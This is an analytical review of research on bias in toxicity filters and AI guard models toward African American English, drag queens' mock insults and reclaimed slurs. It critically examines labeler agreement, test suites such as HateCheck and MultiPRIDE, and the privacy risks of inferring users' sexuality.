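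The labelers' overall agreement was low, between 0.06 and 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha. Chance and colleagues cite 0.80 as the threshold for high agreement. The overall scores are roughly averages over seven questions, one of them optional, and agreement varied by question. Labelers agreed most on whether the slur was derogatory (0.33 for the b-word, 0.27 for the f-word and 0.19 for the n-word). On whether a moderation system should report the post if an outsider had written it, agreement was 0.25 for the b-word and 0.24 for the f-word, but −0.06 for the n-word.

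With so little agreement, another six people from the same community could easily have produced different majority labels, so hiring members doesn't settle what the label should be. Christina Chance, who had also worked on *ModelCitizens*, and her new co-authors argue that membership alone can't provide a reliable gold standard.

Interviews with seven of the labelers suggest some reasons. One is that people disagree about who a word belongs to. A trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word because they saw it as belonging to cisgender gay men, though a recruiter looking for LGBTQ labelers would have counted them as an insider. Experience also changes people's views. Both interviewees who had labeled the b-word posts grew up hearing it mostly as an insult to women and encountered the friendly use later, through college, social media and new communities. Some posts also contained too little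 information to judge. One interviewee said of a few lines that seemed to be about women of color, "this could be nothing or hate speech".

The sample is enough to show that members of the same group can disagree. But it is small and self-selected, and the researchers gave the labelers no training, so it can't be used to estimate how much Black, LGBTQ or female social media users disagree in general.

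They did share a tendency to judge outsiders more harshly. They favored reporting n-word posts in 24 percent of their answers when the author belonged to the group, compared with 54 percent when the author was an outsider. The figure rose from 29 to 56 percent for the f-word and from 41 to 56 percent for the b-word.

### If the label is disputed, what is a false positive?

A defender of filters could answer critics by arguing that if members of the group can't agree whether a post is harmful, the post has no true label. Calling it a "false positive" would then only mean that the critic would have decided differently.

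If there are no true labels, as the reply has it, then a filter can't miss hate either, and nobody, including the filter's defenders, could claim that it catches 90 percent of hate. The reply also depends on the assumption that disagreement means there is no right answer. Labelers may just lack information, such as whether "Where are you, dyke, the bar's packed" was sent to a friend or a stranger.

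The evidence is mixed on whether more context reduces disagreement among labelers. When Suvarna and colleagues added a conversation around each post, insiders and outsiders disagreed less about posts about Black and Asian people but more about posts about the other groups. A language model wrote those conversations, so real ones might reduce disagreement more.

Part of the dispute is probably about values, which more context won't settle. In *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of African American English in training data, labelers agreed well on whether a text was in that variety (a kappa of 0.75), but little on whether it was appropriate (0.19) and no better than chance on whether it reinforced stereotypes (−0.02). Labeling a text as toxic involves both kinds of question, how to describe the language and how to judge it.

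Other disagreements look impossible to resolve because researchers asked too few people. In datasets with only five or six labels per comment, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found disagreements that remained no matter how they grouped the raters. They found none in datasets with 70 or more labels per comment, although those comments were also less divisive. They estimate that 20 raters per comment are enough, but many datasets have only three to five.

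The reply does rule out a single false positive rate for reclaimed slurs. When an audit compares guard models with the majority view in Chance and colleagues' corpus, some of the poor agreement comes from the labels. Anyone reporting an error rate for such posts needs to name the raters whose judgments it relies on, as in "according to LGBTQ raters". Goyal and colleagues use "false positives" in this way, for comments that the control pool might rate as more toxic than raters from the group do. The share of group members who object to a post would be more informative still, because it shows how divided they are.

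Researchers can compare ratings of the same text without knowing its correct label. In the experiment by Sap and colleagues, workers gave tweets fewer "offensive" labels when they had first read about the dialect or the author. The labelers of the slur posts disagreed about individual posts, but wanted far more of them reported if the writer was an outsider.

The 2019 study's finding about false flags also mostly holds, because it judged the classifiers against the workers' own labels. Even if those labels were all correct, that would not explain why a classifier trained on them was so much stricter than the workers were with African American English. The finding that classifiers flagged tweets in African American English more than twice as often in the collection of 56 million is weaker, because those tweets had no labels and the finding assumes that both varieties are equally toxic.

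## Toxicity scores on real posts by Black users and drag queens

Researchers run a filter on real posts from two groups and compare how often it flags each group's posts, and it nearly always rates African American English as more toxic. Most of these researchers assume, as Sap and colleagues did, that the two groups write equally toxic posts. In most of the studies, nobody read the posts to check which were harmless. The two sets of posts may differ in swearing and subject matter as well as dialect, and any of these can raise a score.

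Programs that identify the language of a text can be compared across dialects on a task with an agreed right answer, which toxicity scoring lacks. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016) tested one such program, langid.py. It classified 13.2 percent of tweets in African American English as something other than English, compared with 7.6 percent of tweets in white-aligned English. The researchers then read 300 tweets that langid.py or Twitter's own identifier had rejected as non-English, and only three were clearly in another language. Nearly all the rejections were mistakes, and langid.py made more of them on African American English.

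### Inferring dialect from words and locations

Most of the studies below identify African American English with a model from a paper by Blodgett and colleagues. Twitter did not record its users' race or dialect, so the researchers started with the places people tweeted from. They took 59.2 million tweets sent by 2.8 million users in the US in 2013 and looked up the racial makeup of the census block group each tweet came from, a small area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. They then averaged these figures over each user's tweets to roughly estimate the racial makeup of that user's surroundings.

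The model then learns four vocabularies, one each for the Black, white, Hispanic and Asian census categories. Each vocabulary gives every word a probability. The starting estimate is that a user whose block groups are 70 percent Black draws about 70 percent of their words from the Black vocabulary. The model then goes through the tweets hundreds of times, reassigning each word based on how common it is in each vocabulary and which vocabularies the tweet's other words seem to come from. A tweet from a mostly Black neighborhood can therefore get a low estimate for African American English if its words are more typical of other places. Researchers usually count a tweet or a user as "Black-aligned" if the estimate is at least 80 percent.

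The model does detect African American English. Blodgett and colleagues tested 31 spellings that reflect its pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't", and the model associated 30 of them with the Black-aligned vocabulary. Habitual "be" before a verb, as in "I be tripping", was 12 times as common in Black-aligned tweets as in white-aligned ones.

The model estimates dialect from vocabulary, and the words it links to Black neighborhoods include disguised swear words such as "bxtch" and "axx". Swearing can therefore make a tweet more likely to count as African American English, which is a problem for research on toxicity. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because the three grammatical constructions that the researchers checked were most common in tweets with estimates between 70 and 80 percent. They became rarer above that, perhaps because the tweets with the highest estimates were shorter.

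Nor does the estimate measure the author's race.

### Five training sets and two shared words

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a simple word-based classifier on each of five collections of labeled tweets. They then ran the classifiers on random samples from 1.1 million tweets by Black-aligned users and 14.5 million by white-aligned users.

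The classifiers had 11 negative labels and applied nine of them more often to the Black-aligned tweets, between 1.1 and 2.7 times as often. One label showed no difference. Only a "racism" label was more common among the white-aligned tweets, with one classifier giving it to 0.3 percent of them and 0.1 percent of the Black-aligned ones. The widest gaps came from a collection that Davidson and Weber had themselves helped to make. Even the "spam" label was 1.9 times as common among the Black-aligned tweets, a gap that rudeness would not easily explain.

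To see how much of this came from a few words, Davidson and colleagues repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained the n-word in its "-a" form, then using only tweets that contained the b-word. The table shows how many times as often each classifier applied a label to Black-aligned tweets as to white-aligned tweets.

| Training tweets, and who labeled them | Label | All tweets | Tweets with the n-word | Tweets with the b-word |
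|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,849, researchers | Sexism | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 6,909, activists | Sexism | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 24,783, crowdworkers | Hate speech | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 24,783, crowdworkers | Offensive | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 20,360, researchers | Harassment | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 91,951, crowdworkers | Hate speech | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| 91,951, crowdworkers | Abusive | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Most of the gaps shrink when the comparison is limited to tweets that share a word, and a few disappear or reverse. But one group can still be flagged more often because it uses the word more. The classifier trained on 24,783 tweets called over 99 percent of tweets with the n-word hateful or offensive in both groups, so its flag rates for those tweets barely differed. The word appeared in 2.25 percent of Black-aligned tweets and only 0.15 percent of white-aligned ones, so a classifier that flags every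 use of it flags 15 times as large a share of Black-aligned tweets for that word alone.

The one gap that grew has a similar explanation. The classifier trained on the largest collection flagged almost every tweet with the b-word, but it called 7.4 percent of the Black-aligned ones hateful rather than merely abusive, compared with 2.7 percent of the white-aligned ones.

These two words together appeared in at most 4 percent of Black-aligned tweets, so they can't account for most of the original 14-point difference. The classifier trained on 24,783 tweets had flagged 22 percent of Black-aligned tweets as hateful or offensive and 8 percent of white-aligned ones. Other swear words could explain a good part of the rest. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they had no reliable labels for abuse or for the tweeters' race, and can't rule out a real difference in how much abuse the two sets of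 tweets contained.

Better-informed labelers may not solve the problem. Feminist and anti-racism activists labeled one of the collections, and the classifier trained on it still called Black-aligned tweets sexist about twice as often as white-aligned ones (2.3 against 1.2 percent).

### Is it the swearing or the grammar?

Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tried to separate the effects of grammar and word choice. They trained classifiers on two of the same collections, using the language model BERT, and ran them on tweets with a dialect estimate of at least 90 percent. When they replaced the swear words in about 6,000 of these tweets with inoffensive words of similar meaning, the share that the classifiers flagged fell by roughly 20 to 30 percent. The classifiers behaved much the same way whichever of four categories of African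 American English grammar a tweet contained.

This is fairly good evidence that these classifiers reacted to swearing more than to grammar. We can't tell from it how much of the gap between dialects is due to swearing, because replacing the swear words in mainstream tweets would lower their scores too. The search for grammatical features also relied on a dictionary of words and short phrases, which works for habitual "be" but is less suited to detecting a missing "is".

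In some sentences, swearing can't be separated from grammar. One example is "his ass" in "I saw his ass yesterday", a construction that Harris and colleagues note is common across the regional varieties of African American English. Replacing it with "him" removes both a swear word and a feature of the dialect.

Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) seem at first to contradict this in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*. They tested three tools that score toxicity and three that score how positive or negative a text is. They ran them on 500 tweets, the subtitles of 634 film reviews on YouTube, and transcripts of interviews with Black speakers from several parts of the US and white speakers from Ohio. In each text they counted expressions listed in *Black Talk*, a dictionary of African American English. The results did not differ significantly when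 they excluded texts containing swear words.

The two findings are compatible. Harris and colleagues measured how much swearing increases the flagging of tweets that contain it, whereas Resende and colleagues asked whether dialect expressions are still associated with higher scores when nobody swears. In the tweets, swearing affected Perspective's score about four times as much as the dictionary expressions did, but the expressions still had an effect after the researchers controlled for swearing, other categories of words and parts of speech.

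They also looked for pairs of sentences with similar meanings where one had scored among the worst 2.5 percent and the other among the best. In the interviews, the worse-scoring sentence had more dictionary expressions in 77 percent of 243 pairs and fewer in 12 percent. In the film reviews, it had more in 48 percent of 568 pairs and fewer in 37 percent. The standard for similarity was loose, and the pairs combine results from all six tools, so the figures don't give an error rate for any one tool.

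The dictionary count is a bigger problem. The study's totals work out to 0.96 expressions per sentence for the Black interviewees and 0.97 for the white ones. For the film reviewers, the figure is 1.03 for both the Black speakers and the others. The dictionary must therefore match a lot of ordinary English. For sources other than Twitter, the study shows that some tools give worse scores to sentences containing words from the dictionary, but not that they give worse scores to Black speakers.

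The paper's clearest evidence on dialect may be a small test using one pair of sentences. Perspective gave "I can't forget you" a toxicity score of 0.04 and "Cant fuhgit you" 0.24. Detoxify, an open-source classifier, scored them 0.03 and 0.76. Neither sentence contains swearing and both mean the same thing, so the higher scores must come from the spelling or the missing "I". A single pair can't show how common the problem is.

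### More recent tests

In a comparison of 20,000 tweets, published in November 2025, Ghimire found that toxic-bert gave African American English an average toxicity score 1.8 times that of mainstream English. The model also scores particular kinds of abuse separately. African American English's average score was 1.3 times as high for threats, 2.7 times as high for insults and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate" (0.046 against 0.005).

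These results suggest something narrower than the systematic bias Ghimire takes them to prove. The median toxicity score for African American English was about 0.05, far below the average, so a minority of tweets with very high scores must account for most of it. The n-word is a likely reason for the identity hate scores, but Ghimire did not remove slurs or swearing, so the benchmark can't confirm this.

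The test also used tweets from 2013 and an older model, toxic-bert, whose makers now recommend a successor. Davidson et al. and Harris et al. trained their own classifiers for research. These studies explain how such errors arise, but they are a poor guide to the error rates of the guard models many platforms are now adopting.

Before testing guard models on reclaimed slurs, Chance and Chang studied Black Twitter, an informal network of Black users on the site, in *Re-imagining Virtual Communities* (2025). They collected 1,695 tweets from 2024 that contained the n-word, spelled either normally or with an asterisk in place of the "i", which some users do to get past filters. They then made a copy of each tweet with the other spelling and ran both versions through Detoxify.

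On a scale from 0 to 1, spelling the word normally instead of with an asterisk raised the "identity attack" score by 0.307 on average. Because the rest of the tweet stayed the same, this design separates the word's effect from that of its surroundings, which few studies of real posts do. The surroundings still affected the size of the increase, which was 0.462 for tweets that originally spelled the word out but only 0.204 for tweets that originally used the asterisk.

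Chance and Chang didn't know any user's race, so they couldn't tell whether the people who used asterisks were Black users speaking among friends and the others were outsiders. They suggest this at one point, but later call their initial assumption flawed, partly because Black users can also write hateful tweets. They also didn't label the tweets as harmful or harmless, and the asterisk presumably works just as well for a racist who wants to avoid the filter.

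They also surveyed 12 Black social media users in their twenties. Five said they don't use the word themselves, but 11 thought members of the group may use it if they choose, and 10 thought outsiders never should. The sample is tiny, but the people who labeled the slur posts were also stricter with outsiders.

### Drag queens and mock impoliteness

*Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) compared Perspective's toxicity scores for drag queens' Twitter accounts with its scores for white nationalists' accounts. Many of the drag queens' accounts scored higher.

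The researchers explain this through mock impoliteness, the use of words that would insult a stranger but that both people understand as friendly. In an invented example, one performer greets another backstage with "Bitch, who did that to your face?" and both laugh. Studies of LGBTQ speech suggest that people use such exchanges to cope with hostility, since trading insults with friends may make real ones easier to bear. Dias Oliva and colleagues argue that a tool that ignores this function can undermine its own purpose.

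Mock impoliteness is harder for a filter to judge than most African American English. A classifier could in principle learn to ignore a dialect feature such as a dropped "is", which has nothing to do with abuse. But a mock insult, like a slur between friends, is worded like a real one, so a classifier that learned to ignore that wording would also miss real insults.

The contrast between drag queens' and white nationalists' scores combines two separate errors. A white nationalist can call for the removal of a minority in polite language, and a low score for that is missed abuse. But that doesn't show whether a drag queen's high score is wrong. Showing that requires individual posts where the insult was plainly friendly, rather than a ranking of accounts.

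### What the attempted corrections cost

Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used adversarial training to try to make a classifier ignore dialect. In their model, an encoder turns a tweet into numbers, which the classifier uses to predict whether the tweet is abusive. An adversary uses the same numbers to predict whether the tweet is in African American English. Training adjusts the encoder so that the classifier stays accurate but the adversary does no better than chance.

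On the larger of the two crowdworkers' collections, the false positive rate for abuse in African American English fell from 20.9 to 17.7 percent, judged by the workers' labels, while overall accuracy fell from 81.2 to 80.3 percent. Both changes are small, and Xia and colleagues could not lower the false positive rate much further. The adversary could still often detect the dialect, and with longer training the classifier's accuracy dropped sharply.

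On the smaller collection, the false positive rate rose from 38.3 to 42.6 percent, which probably means very little. Workers had labeled 97 percent of the test tweets in African American English as toxic, which left only 49 that the classifier could flag wrongly, so the rise amounts to about two tweets. The skewed labels do show why the method struggles, since a model can learn almost nothing about how toxic and non-toxic tweets in a dialect differ when nearly every example is labeled toxic.

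Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, changed the labels instead. They assumed that a tweet should have the same label as its translation into white-aligned English. They used the language model GPT-3 to translate the training tweets that were written in African American English. If workers had labeled a tweet toxic but a classifier rated its translation harmless, they changed the label to harmless. This changed the labels of 954 of 8,260 tweets. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84 percent of them on average.

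A classifier trained on the new labels wrongly flagged 12.7 percent of harmless tweets in African American English, down from 16.8 percent. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of toxic tweets caught, fell from 92.3 to 91.6. Part of that drop may not reflect worse performance, because the test set still had the workers' original labels, and a classifier that stops repeating their mistakes will score lower on it.

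But the method doesn't isolate dialect, because GPT-3 often removed slurs and swearing as it translated. It turned one tweet with the n-word into "That guy needs anger management". Zhou and colleagues also warn against using the method in practice, since GPT-3's training data probably contained little African American English.

Reducing false flags on swearing hurt the classifier's overall performance much more. The original classifier wrongly flagged 65 percent of harmless tweets that contained swear words. A training method that discouraged it from relying on those words lowered this to 44 percent, but the F1 score fell from 92.3 to 85.6. Swear words are a useful clue to abuse, so a classifier that gives them less weight makes more mistakes elsewhere.

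Zhou and colleagues also ran their classifiers on tweets by people who had stated their own race, so they did not have to guess race from dialect. The original classifier flagged 12.6 percent of Black authors' tweets and 7.2 percent of white authors'. After relabeling, the figures were 10.6 and 6.9 percent. Another method, training only on the third of the tweets that were hardest for a model to learn, cut the rate of wrongful flags on African American English to 13.7 percent with no loss in F1. But that classifier still flagged Black authors 1.8 times as often as white authors, slightly more than the original ratio of 1.7. An improvement measured on dialect may therefore do little for Black users, though these tweets had no toxicity labels to show which flags were wrong.

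## Tests that keep the word and change what it does

In most studies of real posts, nobody checked which flagged posts were harmless. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing their own test sentences as contrast pairs, two texts that share a word or form but differ in whether they do harm. Sabadin and colleagues reprint one from the test suite HateCheck: "That's only natural for a queer like you" and "We fought hard for queer rights". HateCheck labels the first hateful and the second harmless.

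A filter that reacts only to the word "queer" must treat both sentences alike, so it gets exactly one of them wrong at any threshold. Over many pairs, it will flag harmless sentences as often as hateful ones. The useful measure is therefore how much more often, if at all, a filter flags the hateful sentences. Real pairs are not perfectly matched, though. These two sentences share little except "queer", so a filter could also separate them by reacting to the word "rights".

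### Identity terms in fixed sentences

Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw built an early version of this test for *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017). They wrote sentences with a gap and filled it with dozens of identity terms, such as "gay", "Muslim" and "Canadian". Whichever term was used, "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" was harmless and "I hate all ___" was toxic. This gave them 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Since every term appeared in the same sentences, any difference between the terms' false positive rates had to come from the terms themselves.

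One test used a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments. About a tenth of all comments were toxic, so these figures imply that more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. The classifier's false positive rates varied widely between terms, and "queer", "gay" and "lesbian" were among the words it handled worst.

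To repair it, the researchers added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected terms. They assumed the passages were harmless, and 99.5 percent of the 1,000 they checked were. They matched the passages to the comments by length because toxic comments tend to be short, and a classifier can learn to associate short text with toxicity. The variation in false positive rates between terms fell by 29 percent. In a control version with the same number of random passages, it rose by 5 percent, so the improvement came from the harmless uses of these terms, not from the extra data. The classifier still ranked ordinary comments almost exactly as well as before, and its miss rates didn't vary more between terms.

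A related test swaps the term and keeps the sentence. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of classifiers that rate "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as nontoxic. The swap shows that the word causes the different ratings. For identity terms the remedy is fairly clear, since a filter that ignored "gay" would miss little abuse. Slurs are harder to handle, because a filter that ignored them would miss a lot.

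### Reclaimed slurs and harmless swearing in HateCheck

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to slurs, swearing and other features of hate speech. The researchers based its 29 tests on earlier research and on interviews with 21 people at organizations that work on online hate. The suite has 3,728 test cases, averaging about nine words. Five trained annotators judged each case. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped the case and every other case from the same template. The remaining cases are therefore clear-cut, unlike the 300 slur posts that community members labeled with so little agreement.

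They tested four systems in late 2020 and early 2021. Two were BERT classifiers that they trained on the two collections of crowdworker-labeled tweets Sap and colleagues had used. The other two were the commercial services Perspective and SiftNinja. The systems correctly classified 98 to 100 percent of the harmless swearing but only 18.5 to 39.5 percent of the reclaimed slurs. The table shows these results as the share of cases each system flagged, next to the share of hateful cases it flagged.

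| System | Hateful slurs | Reclaimed slurs | Hateful swearing | Harmless swearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller tweet collection | 60% | 60% | 83% | 1% |
| BERT, larger tweet collection | 41% | 67% | 73% | 0% |
| Perspective | 66% | 72% | 100% | 2% |
| SiftNinja | 50% | 81% | 1% | 0% |

Every system flagged reclaimed slurs at least as often as hateful ones, and three flagged the reclaimed ones more often. This is partly because the reclaimed cases use five well-known words, whereas the hateful cases include slurs for other groups, some of which the systems may not have recognized. Even so, these results are what we would expect from filters that detect slurs but not how the speaker is using them.

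Three of the systems flagged most of the hateful swearing and almost none of the harmless kind, so they could learn that some offensive words have harmless uses. Sabadin and colleagues think they did worse on reclaimed slurs because training data contains plenty of harmless swearing and very few friendly slurs. That is plausible, but a filter can also pass the swearing tests by flagging swear words only when they appear with the name of a group. In HateCheck, hateful swearing always comes with a group name, as in "What is it with you fucking women?", and harmless swearing doesn't, as in "That's a great fucking idea". This method doesn't work for reclaimed slurs, because the slur is itself a name for the group.

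The good results on swearing also depend on the researchers' decision to test for hate rather than toxicity. They therefore used Perspective's "identity attack" score and treated tweets as non-hateful if crowdworkers had called them merely offensive. The toxicity classifier that Zhou and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 65 percent of harmless tweets with swear words.

Results on reclaimed slurs varied greatly by word. All four systems did well on the b-word, with 55 of 60 judgments correct, but they got only 2 of 128 right on two forms of the f-word. The BERT classifier trained on the smaller collection correctly judged 17 of the 19 reclaimed uses of the n-word non-hateful, while the other systems got none right. Its success probably came from its training labels rather than an ability to recognize affection. Crowdworkers had labeled many tweets with the n-word "offensive" and not "hate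 speech", and Röttger and colleagues treated the milder label as non-hateful.

The systems also often misjudged sentences that denied a hateful idea. Perspective, the most accurate of the four overall, passed only 3.8 percent of sentences like "No Muslim deserves to die". It passed 84 percent of neutral sentences that mentioned a group, perhaps because of Jigsaw's earlier repair.

Röttger and colleagues warn that a good score shows only that a filter can handle the suite's simple sentences, although failing on them reveals a real weakness. The suite also leaves out cases that depend on a conversation or on who is speaking.

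Dorn, Kezar and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at LGBTQ slurs in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, testing language models on texts based on 109 templates of non-derogatory uses. The models flagged too many of these texts as harmful. They did worst on texts that showed signs of coming from someone the slur targets, even though those signs give a reader the most reason to think the use is friendly.

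### Nine systems on the 300 slur posts

Chance and Chang used the 300 slur posts instead of templates. Each of the three slurs appears in both reclaimed and derogatory posts, though the posts aren't matched pairs. Only 146 came directly from Twitter. Another 141 came from DynaHate, a collection of texts that people wrote to fool hate speech classifiers, so the test posts are probably harder to classify than ordinary ones.

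The researchers tested four general-purpose language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat), four moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard) and Perspective. The general-purpose models labeled the slur as reclaimed or derogatory. Most of the moderation systems can't produce those labels, so the researchers derived them from the systems' usual output. For example, they counted a post as "derogatory" if Llama Guard 3 classified it as unsafe or if Perspective's identity attack score reached 0.7.

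Agreement with the community's majority labels was low overall, with kappas between −0.10 and 0.30, and it differed by slur. It was highest for the b-word, which was also the easiest slur in HateCheck. People of all kinds use the b-word casually, so training data probably contains many more friendly examples of it than of the other slurs. For the n-word, the best kappa was 0.04, from Llama 3, and the rest were zero or negative. With only 100 posts for each slur, a slightly negative kappa is hard to distinguish from zero, so the safest reading is that the systems did no better than chance on the n-word.

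WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and missed a few derogatory ones. Its accuracy was 37 percent, lower than the roughly 41 percent it would have scored by labeling every post derogatory. Llama Guard 3 also flagged most reclaimed posts with the n-word or the f-word. Omni-Moderation gave many reclaimed posts raised scores for hate and harassment, but gave many derogatory posts with the b-word a hate score close to zero.

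Systems made for moderation weren't consistently better or worse than general-purpose models. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, the model it is built on, but WildGuard did worse than WildChat, and Llama 3 and Llama Guard 3 performed about the same. Chance and Chang conclude that whether a reclaimed post stays up depends more on which vendor a platform uses than on the platform's stated policy.

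The test has several weaknesses:

- "Unsafe" doesn't mean "derogatory". A post can use a slur affectionately and still contain a threat or sexual content. This probably matters little for Llama Guard 3, which gave nearly all the posts it flagged the category "hate".
- WildGuard expects a chatbot user's request, not a freestanding post.
- The labelers assumed that the author belonged to the group, but the systems had no such information in the basic test. Some of the disagreement may come from this difference and not from a misreading of the post.
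- The results for Omni-Moderation are unclear. Chance and Chang describe it as a service that returns scores for fixed categories, yet they also report written reasons and "reclaimed" or "derogatory" verdicts from it. They don't explain how a scoring service produced these, so its scores are better evidence than its supposed verdicts.
- All nine systems date from 2024 or earlier. Current models may do better.

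### Explaining reclamation to a model

Chance and Chang tested whether a more detailed prompt helps models recognize reclaimed slurs. Their second prompt defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory" and told the model to assume that the post's author belonged to the targeted group. The F1 score for detecting reclaimed posts rose for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and Omni-Moderation but fell for Llama 3 and WildChat. The new prompt corrected more of Gemma 2's classifications than it made wrong, but it did the opposite for Llama 3 and WildChat.

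For ShieldGemma, the equivalent was the extra policy line about reclaimed language, which raised its F1 score from 0.45 to 0.64. About 59 percent of the posts were reclaimed, so a program that called every post reclaimed would score 0.74. A model can therefore raise its score on this test just by flagging fewer posts.

That seems to be what happened, because the line lowered scores for derogatory posts too. It looks even less selective in the breakdown by slur than in the averages. For the n-word, the probability fell by 0.15 for reclaimed posts and 0.13 for derogatory ones. For the b-word, it fell by 0.02 for reclaimed posts and 0.05 for derogatory ones, although the reclaimed posts should have had the larger drop. These shifts are small, so the verdict changed only for posts that had been just above the threshold of 0.5. An operator could get much the same result by raising the threshold,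 and would miss the same amount of abuse.

The models' written explanations also suggest that the definitions did little to help them interpret the posts. Without definitions, the explanations cited features of the post, such as emojis, or the relationship between the people involved. When the prompt included definitions, the explanations mostly repeated its words, whichever verdict the model gave. For example, "reclamatory" became one of the most distinctive words in explanations of why a post was derogatory. This is weaker evidence than the scores, because a model's explanation doesn't necessarily reveal how it reached its verdict.

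The models' reasons also differed by slur. Models mentioned LGBTQ people without prompting when explaining a reclaimed f-word, but rarely mentioned Black people when explaining a reclaimed n-word until the prompt referred to group membership. Chance and Chang suggest that models have a rich vocabulary for describing the harm a slur does, but a more limited one for describing how a community uses it.

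The second prompt added both the definitions and the assumption that the author is an insider, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The assumption may matter more, since the people who labeled the posts were much stricter when they imagined an outsider had written them. But a platform can't simply assume that every author belongs to the group, because it would then excuse outsiders who use the same words as insults.

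### Word counts and biographies in MultiPRIDE

A platform could instead try to find out who the author is. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that tested this, in which nineteen teams built systems to decide whether an LGBTQ-related term in a social media post was reclaimed. The dataset contained 4,983 posts in Italian, Spanish and English, each labeled by five people. One part of the competition provided only the post, while the other, for Italian and Spanish, also provided the author's profile biography.

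The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for reclaimed and non-reclaimed posts. The baseline is a standard BERT-type model that the organizers trained. Agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha.

| Language | Posts labeled reclaimed | Labelers' agreement | Baseline, post only | Best, post only | Best, with biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 19% | 0.60 | 0.873 | 0.898 | 0.902 |
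| Spanish | 15% | 0.30 | 0.700 | 0.778 | 0.738 |
| English | 9% | 0.16 | 0.576 | 0.642 | n/a |

The English scores are worse than they look, because a program that never answered "reclaimed" would have a macro F1 of about 0.48 just by being right about the other 91 percent of posts. The better English system in *I2C At MultiPRIDE* (Vázquez-Ramos, Mata-Vázquez and Pachón-Álvarez, 2026) scored 0.571, close to that baseline. It found only 21 percent of the reclaimed posts, and only 21 percent of the posts it marked as reclaimed actually were. The labelers agreed so little on the English posts that no system could have matched their majority verdicts very closely.

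*MilaNLP at MultiPRIDE* (Crescenzi, Muti and Nozza, 2026) describes a simple method that came second in Italian. It counts words, word pairs and short strings of letters in each post, then fits a standard statistical model to the counts. The method scored 0.896, which was 0.002 behind the winner and ahead of nearly all the neural networks.

Such a model has no information about who is speaking or why, so its success reflects patterns in the data. In the Italian test set, the misspellings "forcio", "forci" and "forcia", variants of a slur for gay men, appeared 61 times, always in posts labelled reclaimed. The correctly spelled slur was labelled reclaimed 43 times and not reclaimed 105 times. Posts with the word "trans" were labelled reclaimed 5 times and not reclaimed 451 times, which is unsurprising because "trans" isn't normally a slur. A system can score well by learning which spellings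 go with which label, and contrast pairs are meant to reveal when it does this.

The selection of posts helped too. The organizers searched for words such as "pride" and "rainbow", which favors proud declarations over teasing between friends. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that this could let systems rely on surface cues. The "not reclaimed" label covers neutral uses as well as hateful ones, so the scores don't measure how many harmless posts a moderation filter would remove.

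Large language models did poorly in most of the competition. When Crescenzi and colleagues prompted a small Qwen model without training it on the task, it classified 216 of 218 posts as reclaimed. A system using a large language model won only in English, where a team combined Claude 4.5 Haiku with a database of reclaimed terms. The same team's system scored 0.790 in Italian, below the baseline. Claude 4.5 Haiku is a small model from 2025, so this result is a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

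Biographies helped very little. Of the 22 entries that teams submitted both with and without them, 14 did worse with the biography. The biggest gain was about 0.03 and the biggest loss 0.15. Some teams blamed biographies like "Music lover" or "Madrid", which reveal nothing relevant and dilute the post. Crescenzi and colleagues saw a small benefit while developing their system, but on the official test their score fell from 0.896 to 0.883 with biographies.

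An author's identity may still matter, and the people who labeled the slur posts clearly thought it did. But few people state their sexuality in a biography, and those who do may use a slur to insult someone. The relationship between the author and the person addressed may be more useful than either person's identity, but a biography doesn't show it.

### The cost of inferring who is queer

In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) had a large language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, read each post and its author's biography and judge whether the author seemed to belong to the LGBTQ community or side with it. They trained a second model to predict these judgments and combined it with a model that detected reclaimed slurs.

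The combination didn't improve the results. In development, it scored 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for the simpler model, and neither difference was statistically significant. DeepSeek had marked 430 of the 1,086 Italian authors as LGBTQ or sympathetic, but only 207 of the posts were reclaimed, so even knowing exactly who belongs to the community would leave many posts undecided. We also don't know how often DeepSeek's labels were right, because nobody asked the authors.

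Tedeschini and Fasulo recognize that such profiling raises problems of privacy, consent and stereotyping. They used the labels only for training and published no results about individual users. But a platform that did this routinely would hold an estimate of every user's sexuality, which hackers could steal and a government could demand. In countries that criminalize homosexuality, a leak could put people in prison. The filter would also wrongly treat people who keep their sexuality out of their profiles as outsiders and delete more of their posts, and straight people could end up on a list of suspected homosexuals.

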